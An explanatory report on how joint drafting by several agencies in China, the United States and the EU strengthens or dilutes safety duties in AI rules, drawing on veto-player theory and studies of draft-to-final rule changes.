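# How joint authorship by several agencies changes the safety content of AI rules

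## What is a jointly issued AI rule, and how is one negotiated?

Artificial intelligence (AI) seldom falls under one government department. A public chatbot is a publishing tool, a consumer product, a possible means of fraud and part of an industry that most governments want to grow, and a modern state has a separate body for each of these. Bodies that regulate AI together often do so through a joint rule, which two or more public bodies issue in their own names after each has agreed to the text. Seven Chinese agencies signed the country's 2023 rule on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Financial regulators in the United States also issue joint rules. The nearest equivalent in the European Union is a law, the AI Act of 2024, which national governments, parliamentary committees and the European Commission negotiated for about three years.

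Some of these bodies are promotion agencies, whose main task is economic or technological growth. Others are security agencies, whose main task is policing, defence, intelligence or the control of information. A clause that one agency considers the whole point of a rule may seem like a burden to another. This raises the question of what happens to the protective clauses between the first draft and the text that takes effect.

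A safety provision is a duty, ban, test or penalty meant to prevent harm from an AI system, but the harms vary widely. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and for China's internet regulator it has mostly meant content security, or keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of AI output. Safety provisions therefore include both requirements to filter political speech and requirements to test models for dangerous abilities. Negotiators can remove one kind and keep the other.

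A co-author is a body whose agreement the text needed, whether it signed the rule or held a formal vote or veto. The lead drafter is the body that writes the first text and controls the revisions. How far a co-author can push the lead drafter depends on the arrangement between them, and four are common:

- Joint signature: every body puts its name to the text, so one that withholds its signature can hold the rule up or drop out of it.
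- Compulsory consultation: one body issues the rule but must first ask others for their views. It can usually still refuse their requests, and in that case they are not co-authors.
- Central review: a body above the agencies, such as the White House or China's State Council, scrutinises a draft and can send it back. (In China some of this scrutiny comes after the rule is out.)
- Co-legislation: two or more institutions amend the same bill, which becomes law only when they approve an identical version.

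Real procedures stack these on top of one another, and China's is a good example.

### How a Chinese joint rule comes about

Nearly all of China's binding AI rules are departmental rules, which are issued by ministries and similar bodies. Departmental rules rank below administrative regulations, which are issued by the State Council (China's cabinet), and those rank below the statutes of the national legislature. The AI rules are titled "measures" or "provisions", although English-language writers often call them regulations.

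Article 92 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) applies when a matter falls within the powers of two or more departments. The departments must either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or make a rule jointly. Under Article 9 of the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017), a rule that one department makes alone on such a matter is "null and void".

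Neither article sets a test for when a matter falls within a second department's authority, so the lead drafter has some discretion over whom to invite. Leaving out a relevant ministry is risky because departmental rules all have equal rank under the Legislation Law. The excluded ministry could issue a conflicting rule, and the State Council would have to decide which one applied. A joint rule also draws on the powers of every department that signs it, since each may make rules only within its own authority.

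The full Chinese text of the same procedural regulations, which accompanies the State Council's amending decision, *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), sets out the steps from draft to signature. A department first enters the project in its yearly plan. If the draft concerns other departments' duties, Article 17 requires the drafter to seek their views in full. Unless the draft must be kept secret, the drafter also publishes it with an explanation and takes public comments, normally for at least 30 days. The draft then goes to the department's legal office with a statement of the objections and how the drafter handled them.

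That office may shelve the draft or send it back if other departments seriously dispute the main provisions and the drafter has not properly consulted them. If a disagreement persists, the office tries to mediate, may commission outside experts to assess the contested points, and finally refers the dispute to the department's leaders. A meeting of the ministry or commission makes the decision. If the rule is joint, the heads of all the departments then sign it, and it is numbered in the lead department's series.

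This escalation process runs only within the department reviewing the draft, and it includes no one to settle a dispute between two ministries of equal rank that cannot agree on a joint text. On paper, a minister can stop the joint rule by refusing to sign. In practice, someone higher up can pressure the minister. The Communist Party's commissions and the State Council are the obvious candidates, but the regulations don't cover that part of the process.

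The regulations require the drafter to record other departments' objections for the legal office, but no article requires anyone to publish that record. The regulations also do not specify whether consultation comes before or after public comment. A draft that the internet regulator publishes alone may therefore already contain concessions to ministries whose names appear only on the final version. Comparing the two texts can show the later bargaining but may miss what was agreed before the draft was published.

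Most central review of a departmental rule happens after the agencies sign it, too late to shape the bargain between co-authors. Departments must file a new rule within 30 days. According to NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* (2024), the Ministry of Justice then reviews it on the State Council's behalf, generally within two months. The ministry checks whether the rule exceeds the department's powers, contradicts higher law or departs from the Party leadership's major decisions. It can demand corrections and, if those fail, refer the rule to the State Council, which can annul it. The ministry reported finding 75 problematic pieces of legislation in 2023, of which 23 were administrative rules, a category that includes rules made by local governments as well as ministries.

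### The Chinese agencies and the order of their names

Outsiders know these agencies' formal mandates far better than the politics among them. Sheehan gives one of the fuller accounts in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, but warns that parts of it are informed speculation because turf wars inside the Chinese bureaucracy are so hard to see.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and it has been the lead drafter and main enforcer of the country's binding AI rules. It is also the office of a Party commission that Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, now chairs, which puts it close to the top leadership. In the terms above, the CAC is a security agency, though its idea of security is widening. Content security was the core motive for its rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Over roughly the past two years, Sheehan adds, the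 CAC and the bodies under it have also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the chief economic planner and the clearest case of a promotion agency. It had little to do with AI rules until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. The leadership then apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though nobody has announced that role. Sheehan has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs runs a cross-government working group but could not confirm it. It is also unclear how well the coordination works. In 2023, the National Data Administration, a newer body under the NDRC with a mandate to put data to economic use, also took over part of the CAC's authority over data.

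The other regular participants have narrower interests. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's AI rules. Its institutes and standards bodies do much of the technical work behind those rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology did much of China's early AI planning, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has served mainly as the office of a Party commission on science and has played a smaller part in domestic regulation. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles law enforcement.

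The first signature on a joint rule identifies the lead department, but convention explains at least part of the order that follows. The CAC signed the 2023 generative AI rule first, followed by the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. After the CAC, that is the order in which the State Council customarily lists its departments. Analysts often read signature order as a ranking. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the cycles of Chinese AI policy notes the NDRC's second place and describes signature order as a partial measure of bureaucratic influence, with such rankings feeding into budgets and careers. The paper offers no evidence for that general claim. The NDRC's decision to sign at all is probably more significant than its position. According to Sheehan, it has been the second signatory on key AI rules since mid-2023, after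 years in which it had only a limited role in AI policy.

### The NDRC's consistency checks

The commission can also influence other ministries' texts without signing them, through what China's government calls assessments of the consistency of macro-policy orientation. Before a ministry issues a policy document, officials check whether its content and timing fit the government's economic line. The practice grew out of the Covid years. According to a briefing by an economist at a state think tank, described in *Reading between the lines of CEWC Report* (Liu, 2023), leaders realised in late 2021 that well-meant policies in separate fields could together cause unintended harm.

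NDRC official Yuan Da told a press conference that the check began in 2022 and weighed a new policy's effect on the economy and on public expectations (Global Times, 2024). Yuan said it should cover non-economic policies too. He also called for more policies that support growth and employment, and for caution about "contractionary and restrictive measures". A duty on AI developers to test or filter their products is a restrictive measure, so a check run with that caution tends to discourage new safety provisions, or at least expensive ones. The NDRC (2026) told the national legislature in March that the assessment would cover both new and existing policies, economic and non-economic.

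It is harder to establish how much power this gives the commission over an AI rule. Liu's economist, who spoke anonymously, said that ministries assess their own documents and submit them to the NDRC for a final review. Zichen Wang, a commentator who republished the piece, called this a de facto veto. The official statements confirm the check but do not say that the NDRC makes the final decision. The sources also use different terms for the documents being assessed. The economist spoke of *guifanxing wenjian*, a term that Chinese lawyers usually keep for documents ranking below formal departmental rules, whereas the Carnegie Endowment describes the assessments as applying to new regulations, with particular attention to business sentiment. None of these accounts includes an example of an AI rule that the NDRC delayed or rewrote in this way.

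The NDRC's check also doesn't fit neatly into the four arrangements. The commission is formally one department among others, so its scrutiny is not central review, even if it sometimes works that way. It may also both assess and sign the same AI rule.

In May 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed a revision that added a similar requirement to the procedure for State Council administrative regulations, which rank above departmental rules. The revision has been in force since July 1. Zhang (2026), in an interview with the Ministry of Justice for *People's Daily*, reports that drafts must now stay consistent with macro-policy orientation and that drafting departments must explain the risks they foresee and how they plan to handle them. The revision does not govern departmental rules, so the CAC can keep drafting joint AI rules under the older procedure. It would apply if China instead regulated AI through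 the State Council, the other route that Article 92 allows.

The revision also provides faster handling for urgent regulations of limited scope if they involve no "significant disputes among relevant parties", according to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). The June 2025 draft was stricter. It would have kept a project out of the annual legislative plan while stakeholders had major disagreements over it, according to NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025). The Ministry of Justice, describing the final text, referred instead to a project's maturity and urgency. Even the milder version gives a drafting department in a hurry a reason to settle with an objecting ministry.

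### The United States

An American agency can make binding rules only if Congress has given it the power to do so. For most rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final text. A joint rule is several rules in one document. The agencies publish a single notice, but each adopts the text under its own statute, by its own vote or signature, and usually enters it in its own part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

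Agencies sometimes choose to issue a rule jointly, and sometimes Congress orders them to, most often in finance, where several regulators supervise different firms in the same business. An order to act jointly gives each agency leverage over the others. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six financial regulators to write joint rules on bankers' incentive pay within nine months, but in 2024 some of them were still proposing a text.

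More commonly, one agency writes the rule and others comment on it through a review run by the White House. Under President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866, agencies send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before proposing them and again before finalising them. A rule can count as significant because of its economic effect (the order's original threshold is $100 million a year) or because it would interfere with another agency's plans. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a draft. It weighs costs and benefits and circulates the draft to other departments, so commerce or defence officials can mark up another agency's rule. If OIRA cannot settle a disagreement between agencies, it goes to the President, or to the Vice President at the President's request. Disputes over individual export licences follow a separate procedure.

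The order's disclosure duties are useful for tracing changes to a rule. After the rule is published, the agency must identify the substantive changes between the draft it sent to OIRA and the final text, and say which of them OIRA suggested or recommended. OIRA must release the documents it exchanged with the agency. China has no equivalent requirements for departmental rules. The US record omits concessions made in informal talks before the agency formally submits its draft. OIRA also often passes on other departments' remarks as unnamed "interagency comments", so a reader may learn that someone objected but not who. Independent regulators, including the main financial ones, were outside this review for three decades, until an executive order of February 2025 brought them under it, with an exception for monetary policy.

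### The European Union

The European Commission is normally the only body that can propose EU laws. One of its departments, called directorates-general, leads the drafting and must consult the Commission's legal service and the other departments with an interest in the subject. A department that objects can escalate the dispute to the commissioners' private offices, and the commissioners then adopt the proposal collectively. The first official text the public sees is already a compromise between, for example, the officials responsible for industry and those responsible for justice.

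The proposal then goes to two co-legislators. In the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments, officials negotiate the text in specialised working parties. The economy, interior, justice and other ministries in each country have already argued over their official's instructions, generally in private. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency drafts compromises, ambassadors take up what the working parties could not resolve, and ministers approve a common position. For most laws, approval requires 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. A single ministry therefore has no veto and must first persuade its own government, which then needs support from other governments.

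In the European Parliament, a committee prepares the amendments. When a subject falls equally within the remit of two committees, they can work as a joint committee, with a lead negotiator from each and a common vote, as the internal market and civil liberties committees did on the AI Act. Once the Parliament and the Council have each settled their position, small teams from the Parliament, the Council presidency and the Commission meet in trilogues, which are closed talks to settle the final wording. They work from a table with four columns, three for the institutions' opening positions and a fourth for the emerging compromise. In 2018, the General Court of the EU ruled in *De Capitani v Parliament* that the institutions could not treat the fourth column as confidential by default. It still seldom becomes public during the talks except through leaks or a request for documents. After the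 talks, the Parliament and the Council must both formally approve the agreed text.

### How far the three systems compare

In China, ministries sign rules jointly. In the United States, agencies more often comment on a rule that one of them issues, and in the EU, national ministries bargain inside a legislature. The term "co-author" covers a Chinese ministry whose minister signs, an American regulator that adopts a common text, and the Council of the EU, but these bodies hold different kinds of power. A US department that comments through OIRA may get everything it wants without being a co-author.

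The available evidence also differs between China, the US and the EU. In China, one agency's draft can often be compared with the final version issued by several, but there is almost no record of who asked for which change. Companies and scholars submit comments in the same weeks, so even a change that suits the NDRC perfectly may have come from someone else. US records show more about who asked for what when a rule went through OIRA, but there are few truly joint AI rules. In the EU, the positions of the three institutions are documented, but disputes between ministries within each government mostly are not. Many of the people changing the text are also elected politicians who don't represent an agency. A clause may therefore be weakened by party politics or national industry interests as much as by the need for ministries to agree.

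## Why would adding authors weaken or strengthen a safety duty?

If a rule needs the agreement of a body that dislikes one of its clauses, that clause will probably come out weaker. This report calls that dilution, meaning a change between draft and final text that makes a safety provision narrower, vaguer or optional, delays it, or weakens the penalties for breaking it. Political science has a formal argument for expecting dilution. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis was comparing whole political systems, including their presidents, legislative chambers and parties, but a ministry that can refuse to sign a joint rule is in much the same position.

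Policy generally becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart. This makes a rule more stable, but a stable rule can be strict or lax. According to *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter of the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, more specific predictions also depend on who proposes a change and who only reacts to it.

### A worked example

Suppose the strictness of one duty, such as testing an AI model before release, runs from 0 (no rule) to 10. An internet regulator's ideal is 8, which it would choose if it wrote the rule alone. An industry ministry's ideal is 3, because companies want the certainty of a rule but do not want to pay much for it. Each body prefers whichever text is nearer its ideal.

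Now both have to sign. With no rule, the ministry is 3 points from its ideal, so it will accept any rule up to 6, which is 3 points away on the other side. (At exactly 6 it is indifferent, and is assumed to sign.) The regulator is 8 points from its ideal without a rule, so it would take any rule over none. If the regulator drafts and can make a final offer, it writes 6. If the ministry does, it writes 3, and the regulator signs. The second signature therefore weakens the duty by 2 points at best and 5 at worst. If neither side can make a final offer, they will settle somewhere between 3 and 6.

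If a rule of 5 already exists, however, it stays where it is, because the regulator wants to move it up towards 8, the ministry wants to move it down towards 3, and each rejects what the other proposes. The same holds for any existing rule between 3 and 8. The regulator can't tighten the duty, but it can stop the ministry from loosening it if the political mood turns against regulation.

| Existing rule | Result if the regulator drafts | Result if the ministry drafts |
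|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 (a ban) | 8 | 6 |

The least intuitive result is in the second row, where a weak existing rule of 2 leaves the ministry only 1 point from its ideal, so it will accept nothing above 4. The regulator ends up worse off than if it had started with no rule. A ministry that expects a strict rule therefore has a reason to offer a token one first.

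Now suppose there is a second duty, such as keeping sexual material away from children, on which both bodies want 8 and no rule exists yet. The new rule will be set at 8 whoever drafts it. Agencies that disagree sharply about testing can therefore still write a strict clause on children.

Putting the two duties into one text can save the contested one. Suppose each body judges a text by its total distance from what it wants on the two issues. If the ministry refuses to sign, it is 3 points away on testing and 8 on children, or 11 in total. If it signs the regulator's ideal text, which sets both duties at 8, it is only 5 points away. A regulator that can insist on a single package therefore gets everything it wants. The ministry's best response is to ask for the testing duty to be handled separately.

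The strength of a safety duty depends less on the number of signatures than on the most reluctant body whose agreement the text really needs. In the original case, a third co-author whose ideal is 5 changes nothing, because it would accept every text that the ministry accepts. A third co-author whose ideal is 2 would refuse anything above 4, so the regulator's best offer drops from 6 to 4. One or two agencies may therefore have determined the final shape of a Chinese rule that seven signed.

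Several of these assumptions are doubtful. Real agencies don't know exactly where the others' limits lie. Having no rule may also not be an option. If China's leadership has made clear that it wants a rule this year, a minister who blocks it will face consequences, so the regulator can push past 6. Some participants also have no veto, such as an outvoted government in the Council of the EU or a US department that only comments on another agency's rule.

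Conversely, an agency can block a decision without openly objecting. *Agencies as Adversaries* (Farber and O'Connell, 2016) describes a long fight over releasing detainees from Guantánamo Bay. The State Department negotiated transfers with foreign countries, but Congress had required the defence secretary to certify that each transfer met strict security conditions. A former State Department official recalled that Pentagon officials offered no counterargument in meetings, and "then nothing would happen". A clause can disappear from an AI rule in the same way, with no written objection on record.

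### What a second agency can add

The example also treats each agency's preferences as fixed, but much of the case for joint authorship is that agencies learn from one another or, when another agency is watching, do things they would otherwise neglect.

Freeman and Rossi (2012) make this case at length in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. Their term "shared regulatory space" covers areas where Congress has given several agencies overlapping powers, or separate powers over parts of the same problem. They describe joint rulemaking as something like a negotiation between agencies, and their main example is the 2010 standard for new cars in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for greenhouse gases and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for fuel economy. Each agency acted under its own law and had its own computer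 model of what carmakers could afford.

The two agencies formed joint technical teams and pooled their data. NHTSA revised parts of its model based on EPA research, and the EPA had to answer NHTSA's concern that lighter cars might be more dangerous in a crash. They also had to reconcile their penalties, because NHTSA's law let manufacturers pay fines instead of meeting the standard and the EPA's did not. Several European makers of high-performance cars had long paid the fines. The agencies settled on a temporary, easier way to comply for manufacturers that sold few cars.

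The joint car rule is a good example of pooled expertise, but conditions favoured cooperation. President Obama wanted the rule, carmakers wanted one federal standard instead of several, and both agencies answered to the same White House. (Freeman worked there on energy and climate policy in 2009 and 2010.) The example also doesn't show whether the EPA alone would have written a stricter rule.

Freeman and Rossi's second argument is that agencies sharing responsibility for a rule have a reason to monitor each other, and that a lobby has to win over more than one of them to control the outcome. But they concede that where each agency has a veto, capturing a single one could block the whole effort. For AI rules, this implies, as the veto-player result does, that a company hoping to stop a new testing duty needs the support of only one agency, while a company hoping to repeal an existing duty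 needs the support of all of them.

The argument about neglected aims seems stronger. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that agencies with several goals neglect those that are hard to measure and that interfere with a more measurable main goal. Biber's central case is the US Forest Service, which must protect wildlife and water as well as supply timber, and which critics have long accused of putting timber first. Such an agency can fail at a secondary goal without being lazy or captured, because its staff, habits and reputation are built around the main goal.

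A lone AI regulator could easily have the same problem. Officials can count forbidden sentences in a chatbot's output much more easily than they can count the users who became dependent on it or the disasters that a test prevented. On Biber's reasoning, a regulator whose main job is content security would tend to neglect those other harms even when its mandate covers them, and a co-author from health, education or policing might bring attention back to them.

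The best evidence comes from dam licensing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydroelectric projects, and for decades it cared mostly about approving them quickly. In 1986 Congress required it to take the comments of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied the effect in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005). Biber reports that FERC consistently attached more environmental conditions to licences after the change, and that this increase was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies.

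It is less certain how much of that the wildlife agencies caused, since Congress had changed FERC's legal duties at the same time. *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process*, an analysis of nearly 500 licences issued between 1983 and 2005, found that legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influences on FERC's decisions. An outside agency backed by a statute may therefore achieve much more than one that only takes part in the discussions.

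The wildlife agencies were also advisers, not co-authors. Biber notes that a lead agency can ignore advice, and that agencies are often reluctant to criticise one another publicly when doing so is politically risky. A body whose approval is legally required has more influence, but its involvement causes more delay and litigation. Biber's examples of this stronger role include the White House's cost-benefit review, where the neglected goal is economic efficiency. This reasoning supports adding whichever aim the lead drafter neglects, and that may be growth. The case for involving a wildlife agency in dam licensing would also support involving an economic planner in AI safety rules, on the grounds that a safety regulator tends to overlook costs.

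Security agencies also disagree with one another at times. In 2016 the Federal Bureau of Investigation was in court to force Apple to break into a mass shooter's iPhone. According to Farber and O'Connell, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies worried that techniques for defeating encryption could be turned against the United States, and the State Department feared that China or Egypt would use them to repress their own citizens. The additional agencies thus defended encryption, a protective technology, against the FBI. Farber and O'Connell think such conflict is sometimes "a feature, not a bug", and that scholars have been too quick to treat it as a defect.

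A weakened clause may be what lawmakers intended rather than a loss. Freeman and Rossi use a bargaining model in which lawmakers disagree about how strict car standards should be and how far to protect established firms. Giving the job to either an environmental agency or a transport agency alone would produce a result that some lawmakers reject, while giving it to both produces a compromise they can all accept. In that situation, a final text softer than the environmental agency's draft is roughly what the lawmakers intended. It is still dilution, but showing that it was a mistake would require a separate argument.

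### Bargaining inside the Chinese state

The usual argument for applying this reasoning to China, even though a single party controls every ministry, is a theory called fragmented authoritarianism. It goes back to Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988). They studied energy decisions, including the long argument over the Three Gorges dam, and found that authority below the very top was divided among ministries and provinces. Bodies of equal rank could not give each other orders, so a project moved forward only when the main ones agreed, which often took years of bargaining. Senior officials could break a deadlock, but they did not have time to break every one.

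For AI rules, this suggests that ministries have close to a veto on a matter unless the leadership is watching it, in which case their power to block is much weaker. The leadership has long paid attention to content security. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities is newer and probably has fewer protectors at the top, so an economic ministry could weaken it with less risk.

However, the theory is almost forty years old and is based on a period of market reform when Beijing was delegating power to lower levels. Xi Jinping has since moved much of that power back into Party commissions, so deadlocks between ministries may now reach the top leadership sooner.

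### What happened with joint rules outside AI

There is little good evidence on joint authorship, and most of it covers who works together rather than how the text changes. Freeman and Rossi obtained counts from the US National Archives showing that 139 of 3,572 federal rules (3.9 percent) in 2010 were joint. They found no in-depth academic analysis of joint rulemaking.

US agencies issued almost 3,000 joint rules between 1997 and 2016, mostly by choice rather than on orders from Congress or the President. Among 32 agencies over the four presidential terms to 2012, pairs that were ideologically close to each other and distant from the President were the most likely to write a rule together. They did so in about 30 percent of cases, significantly more often than other pairs.

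One explanation is that writing a rule jointly protects the agencies involved. A joint rule takes more work than a solo rule because drafts go up and down two chains of command until everybody is satisfied, so a finished one is a sign that more than one set of experts thinks it worthwhile. The agencies also share any punishment from above. The White House's regulatory review office asked for changes to joint rules about 13.5 percentage points less often than to rules from a single agency. A safety duty that gets through bargaining between two agencies may therefore be less likely to be changed in central review.

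These numbers can't show whether joint authorship dilutes a safety duty. Agencies that choose their partners will tend to choose ones that already agree with them, which leaves little to bargain away. But China's internet regulator often has less choice of partners. A low rate of requested changes also doesn't show how strict the rules were, or what the agencies had given up before the White House saw them.

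Research on the European Commission examines the bargaining more directly. In *Which Policy for Europe?* (2014), Miriam Hartlapp, Julia Metz and Christian Rauh reconstructed how Commission departments arrived at dozens of legislative proposals. They describe departments competing over both policy and jurisdiction. The department in charge of a proposal has an obvious advantage because it controls the draft. This fits the worked example's result about who drafts, but only loosely, because the commissioners can settle a dispute that two Chinese ministries might have to resolve between themselves.

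### What the texts should show

If the veto-player account is broadly right, it should leave marks that a comparison of drafts and final texts can find.

The lead drafter should get more of what it wants than the other agencies. If the internet regulator writes the first draft, the final rule should keep that draft's structure and the duties the regulator cares about most, with cuts falling on clauses that are expensive for industry. A final rule that severely weakened the regulator's own priorities would count against this account, unless someone higher up had intervened. However, a regulator that expects to be bargained down may publish a stricter draft than it wants, in which case some of the apparent loss would be concessions it had planned to make.

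Joint authorship should often produce vague compromises. Two agencies that can't agree on a specific requirement can both sign a clause requiring "effective measures", each expecting its own interpretation to prevail. This usually turns a duty of result, which requires a company to achieve an outcome, into a duty of conduct, which requires only reasonable or effective steps towards it. The body that enforces the rule is more likely to get its interpretation accepted, so vague wording weakens the duty less when the enforcer is a strict regulator. If compromise causes the vagueness, it should appear mostly where the agencies' missions conflict. Drafting habits or technical uncertainty would better explain vagueness spread evenly through the text.

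Duties that no signatory opposes should survive almost intact, however many agencies sign. The most likely examples are child protection in any country and content security in China. The duties most at risk are those that cost industry money and are no agency's main job. On one line of argument in this section, a new co-author is likely to weaken duties that burden its clients. On the other, it is likely to add or strengthen duties that belong to its own mission. Both can happen in the same rule, so counting only deleted clauses would be misleading.

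Finally, agencies that sign a rule are likely to protect their own interests through carve-outs, which are exceptions that remove a group of systems, users or purposes from the rule. Exempting one agency's own systems or clients leaves the duty as strict as before for everyone else, so the lead drafter gives up little to win that agency's signature. We would therefore expect policing to be exempt where the police ministry signs, and research to be exempt where the science ministry does. If the same exemptions are just as common in rules that those ministries did not sign, bargaining over signatures probably does not explain them.

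## How can one tell whether a safety provision was weakened, and by whom?

Agencies bargain over particular duties, so a comparison of a draft with its final text has to go duty by duty. The final rule can be longer than the draft and still lack the one duty that mattered. Leahey argues more generally in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that companies comply with individual commands, and that a regulation may contain one of these or a thousand.

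### Splitting, pairing and marking

The first step is to break the earlier and final texts into single duties. Political scientists do this with Institutional Grammar, a method Crawford and Ostrom introduced in 1995. In *IG Parser*, Frantz (2025) gives the example of an officer who must fine and report a violator, which counts as two duties because the officer could do one without the other. The method then sorts each duty into parts: who acts, whether they must or may, what they do and to whom, what triggers the duty, any limits on how they do it, and the sanction if they don't. Under the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a duty with no stated trigger applies "under all conditions". Adding "if a user complains" to the final text therefore narrows the duty, even if every other word stays the same.

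The next step is to match each draft duty with the final duty that has the same function, even if it has moved to another section. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tracked about 12,000 draft duties in rules of the EPA, which often renumbers its sections. When their software accepted only matches within the same section, the share of duties it classed as substantially modified rose from 27 to 62 percent.

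Each duty then gets one of five marks: same, weakened, strengthened, removed or added. Fan and Yao count a duty as the same if a regulated party would behave no differently. Software that measures how similar two sentences look is bad at judging this, since "report within 15 days" and "report within 50 days" look almost identical. Fan and Yao tested how well two people working separately agreed on which changes were editorial and which were substantive. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two people scored 0.82, while the software's agreement with their settled answers was 0.14. Fan and Yao did this coding themselves, so they may share blind spots. Most Chinese AI rules have a few dozen articles, so people can code them by hand.

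If a duty has changed, six questions help to establish the direction:

- Who is covered? A duty on all chatbots is stronger than one on chatbots with a million users.
- What triggers it? Testing before every release is stronger than testing after an accident.
- Is it a duty of result or of conduct? "Prevent" is stronger than "take effective measures to prevent".
- What is the deadline?
- What proof must the company give, and to whom? An outside laboratory's report is stronger than a signed promise.
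- What is the penalty?

A provision can become stronger in one respect and weaker in another. If a testing duty covers twice as many companies but no longer requires an outside laboratory, there is no formula for deciding whether it is weaker overall, so the coder should record both changes. Penalties and exemptions also need care, because they are often in a separate article. Deleting a general penalty article weakens every duty that relied on it, but a careless coder would count only one removal.

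### An invented rule with ten duties

Suppose a regulator publishes a draft rule that sets ten duties for public chatbots, and the final rule comes out several months later, co-signed by other agencies.

| Draft duty | Final rule | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images | No change | Same |
| Keep usage logs for six months | No change | Same |
| Run a complaints channel | No change | Same |
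| Tell users they are talking to a machine | No change | Same |
| Prevent output that helps fraudsters | Take effective measures to prevent it | Weakened |
| Fix a reported fault within 10 days | Within 90 days | Weakened |
| Check the age of every user | Only on services with over a million users | Weakened |
| Block sexual content for users under 14 | For users under 18 | Strengthened |
| Have an outside laboratory test each model, before release, for help with biological weapons | Absent | Removed |
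| Publish a yearly list of serious accidents | Absent | Removed |
| Absent | Warn users after two hours of continuous use | Added |
| Absent | Report leaks of personal data within 24 hours | Added |

Five of the ten draft duties survive at full strength or better (four unchanged and one strengthened), so the survival rate is 50 percent. That figure excludes the two new duties because they had no draft version. The new duties bring the final rule's total back to ten, so anyone who only counted duties would conclude that nothing had been lost.

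The 50 percent is misleading too, because it gives the weapons test the same weight as the image label. If the weapons test counts as much as the other nine draft duties together, the survival rate falls to 5 in 18, or 28 percent. Someone who cares mainly about children would look at the age check, which got weaker, and the block on sexual content, which got stronger. Any choice of weights is a value judgement, so it is better to publish the whole table, with the harm each duty addresses, than to rely on one percentage.

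### What happens to duties in ordinary US rules

It is hard to judge whether losing two duties out of ten is a lot without knowing how many a rule usually loses. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) provide a baseline in *DOCKET*, using rules from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used a language model to extract each obligation, permission, prohibition, condition and exception from about 17,000 proposed and 22,000 final rules. The model compared the two lists for each rulemaking and marked every provision as same, modified, removed or added.

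The comparison covers 6,954 rulemakings with usable text for both the proposed and final rules, and about 163,000 proposed provisions. About 49 percent of those provisions stayed the same, 8 percent were modified and 43 percent disappeared. Agencies also added nearly 72,000 provisions, or 44 percent of those in the final rules. Each provision could be paired with only one other, so if an agency split a duty in two, one half would count as new.

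The "modified" label covers both weakened and strengthened provisions, so a deadline that moves from 30 days to 90 gets the same label as one that moves from 90 to 30. Spangher and colleagues had a model sort the modified provisions into 14 types of change, including looser and tighter thresholds, longer and shorter deadlines, and weaker and stronger enforcement, but they give no totals for these directional types. They report that 39 percent of the changes were cosmetic or only clarified a definition, and that another 24 percent were pairs about different topics that the model should not have matched. Direction is also easy to get wrong. In the first version of this sorting, 46 percent of the cases labelled stricter were errors, because the model failed to distinguish burdens on the agency from burdens on the companies it regulates.

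The human checks were limited. According to the main text, annotators validated 50 labels at each of eleven steps, but the appendix describes one annotator who checked no more than ten per step and could see the model's answer. That annotator accepted all ten pairings of proposed and final provisions, a result compatible with an error rate of about one in four. A second review by a language model reclassified roughly 20 percent of pairs.

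Other research supports some of these figures better than others. About 48 percent of the EPA duties that Fan and Yao tracked were unchanged, close to the 49 percent in DOCKET. Estimates of how many duties were removed differ widely. Fan and Yao found that about 2 percent were removed, while Leahey, using 954 pairs of proposed and final rules, found that only 32 percent survived in recognisable wording. Much of this gap probably comes from how the studies matched duties. Leahey's method counts a heavily reworded duty as removed, while Fan and Yao's accepts a loose resemblance anywhere in the final rule, so a deleted duty can easily be matched to a different one.

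Duties often change or disappear in US rules, most of which have a single author, so a missing duty in a joint AI rule is by itself weak evidence that the agencies fought over it. A switch from "must" to "may" would be more striking, since Leahey found that fewer than 1 percent of surviving duties changed in that way.

### Why the culprit is hard to identify

Between the draft and the final text, companies comment and lobby, the economy may worsen, and political leaders may give orders. Any of these can lead to the same changes an industry ministry would seek. The dispute over what softened China's 2023 generative AI rule is largely about which of them mattered.

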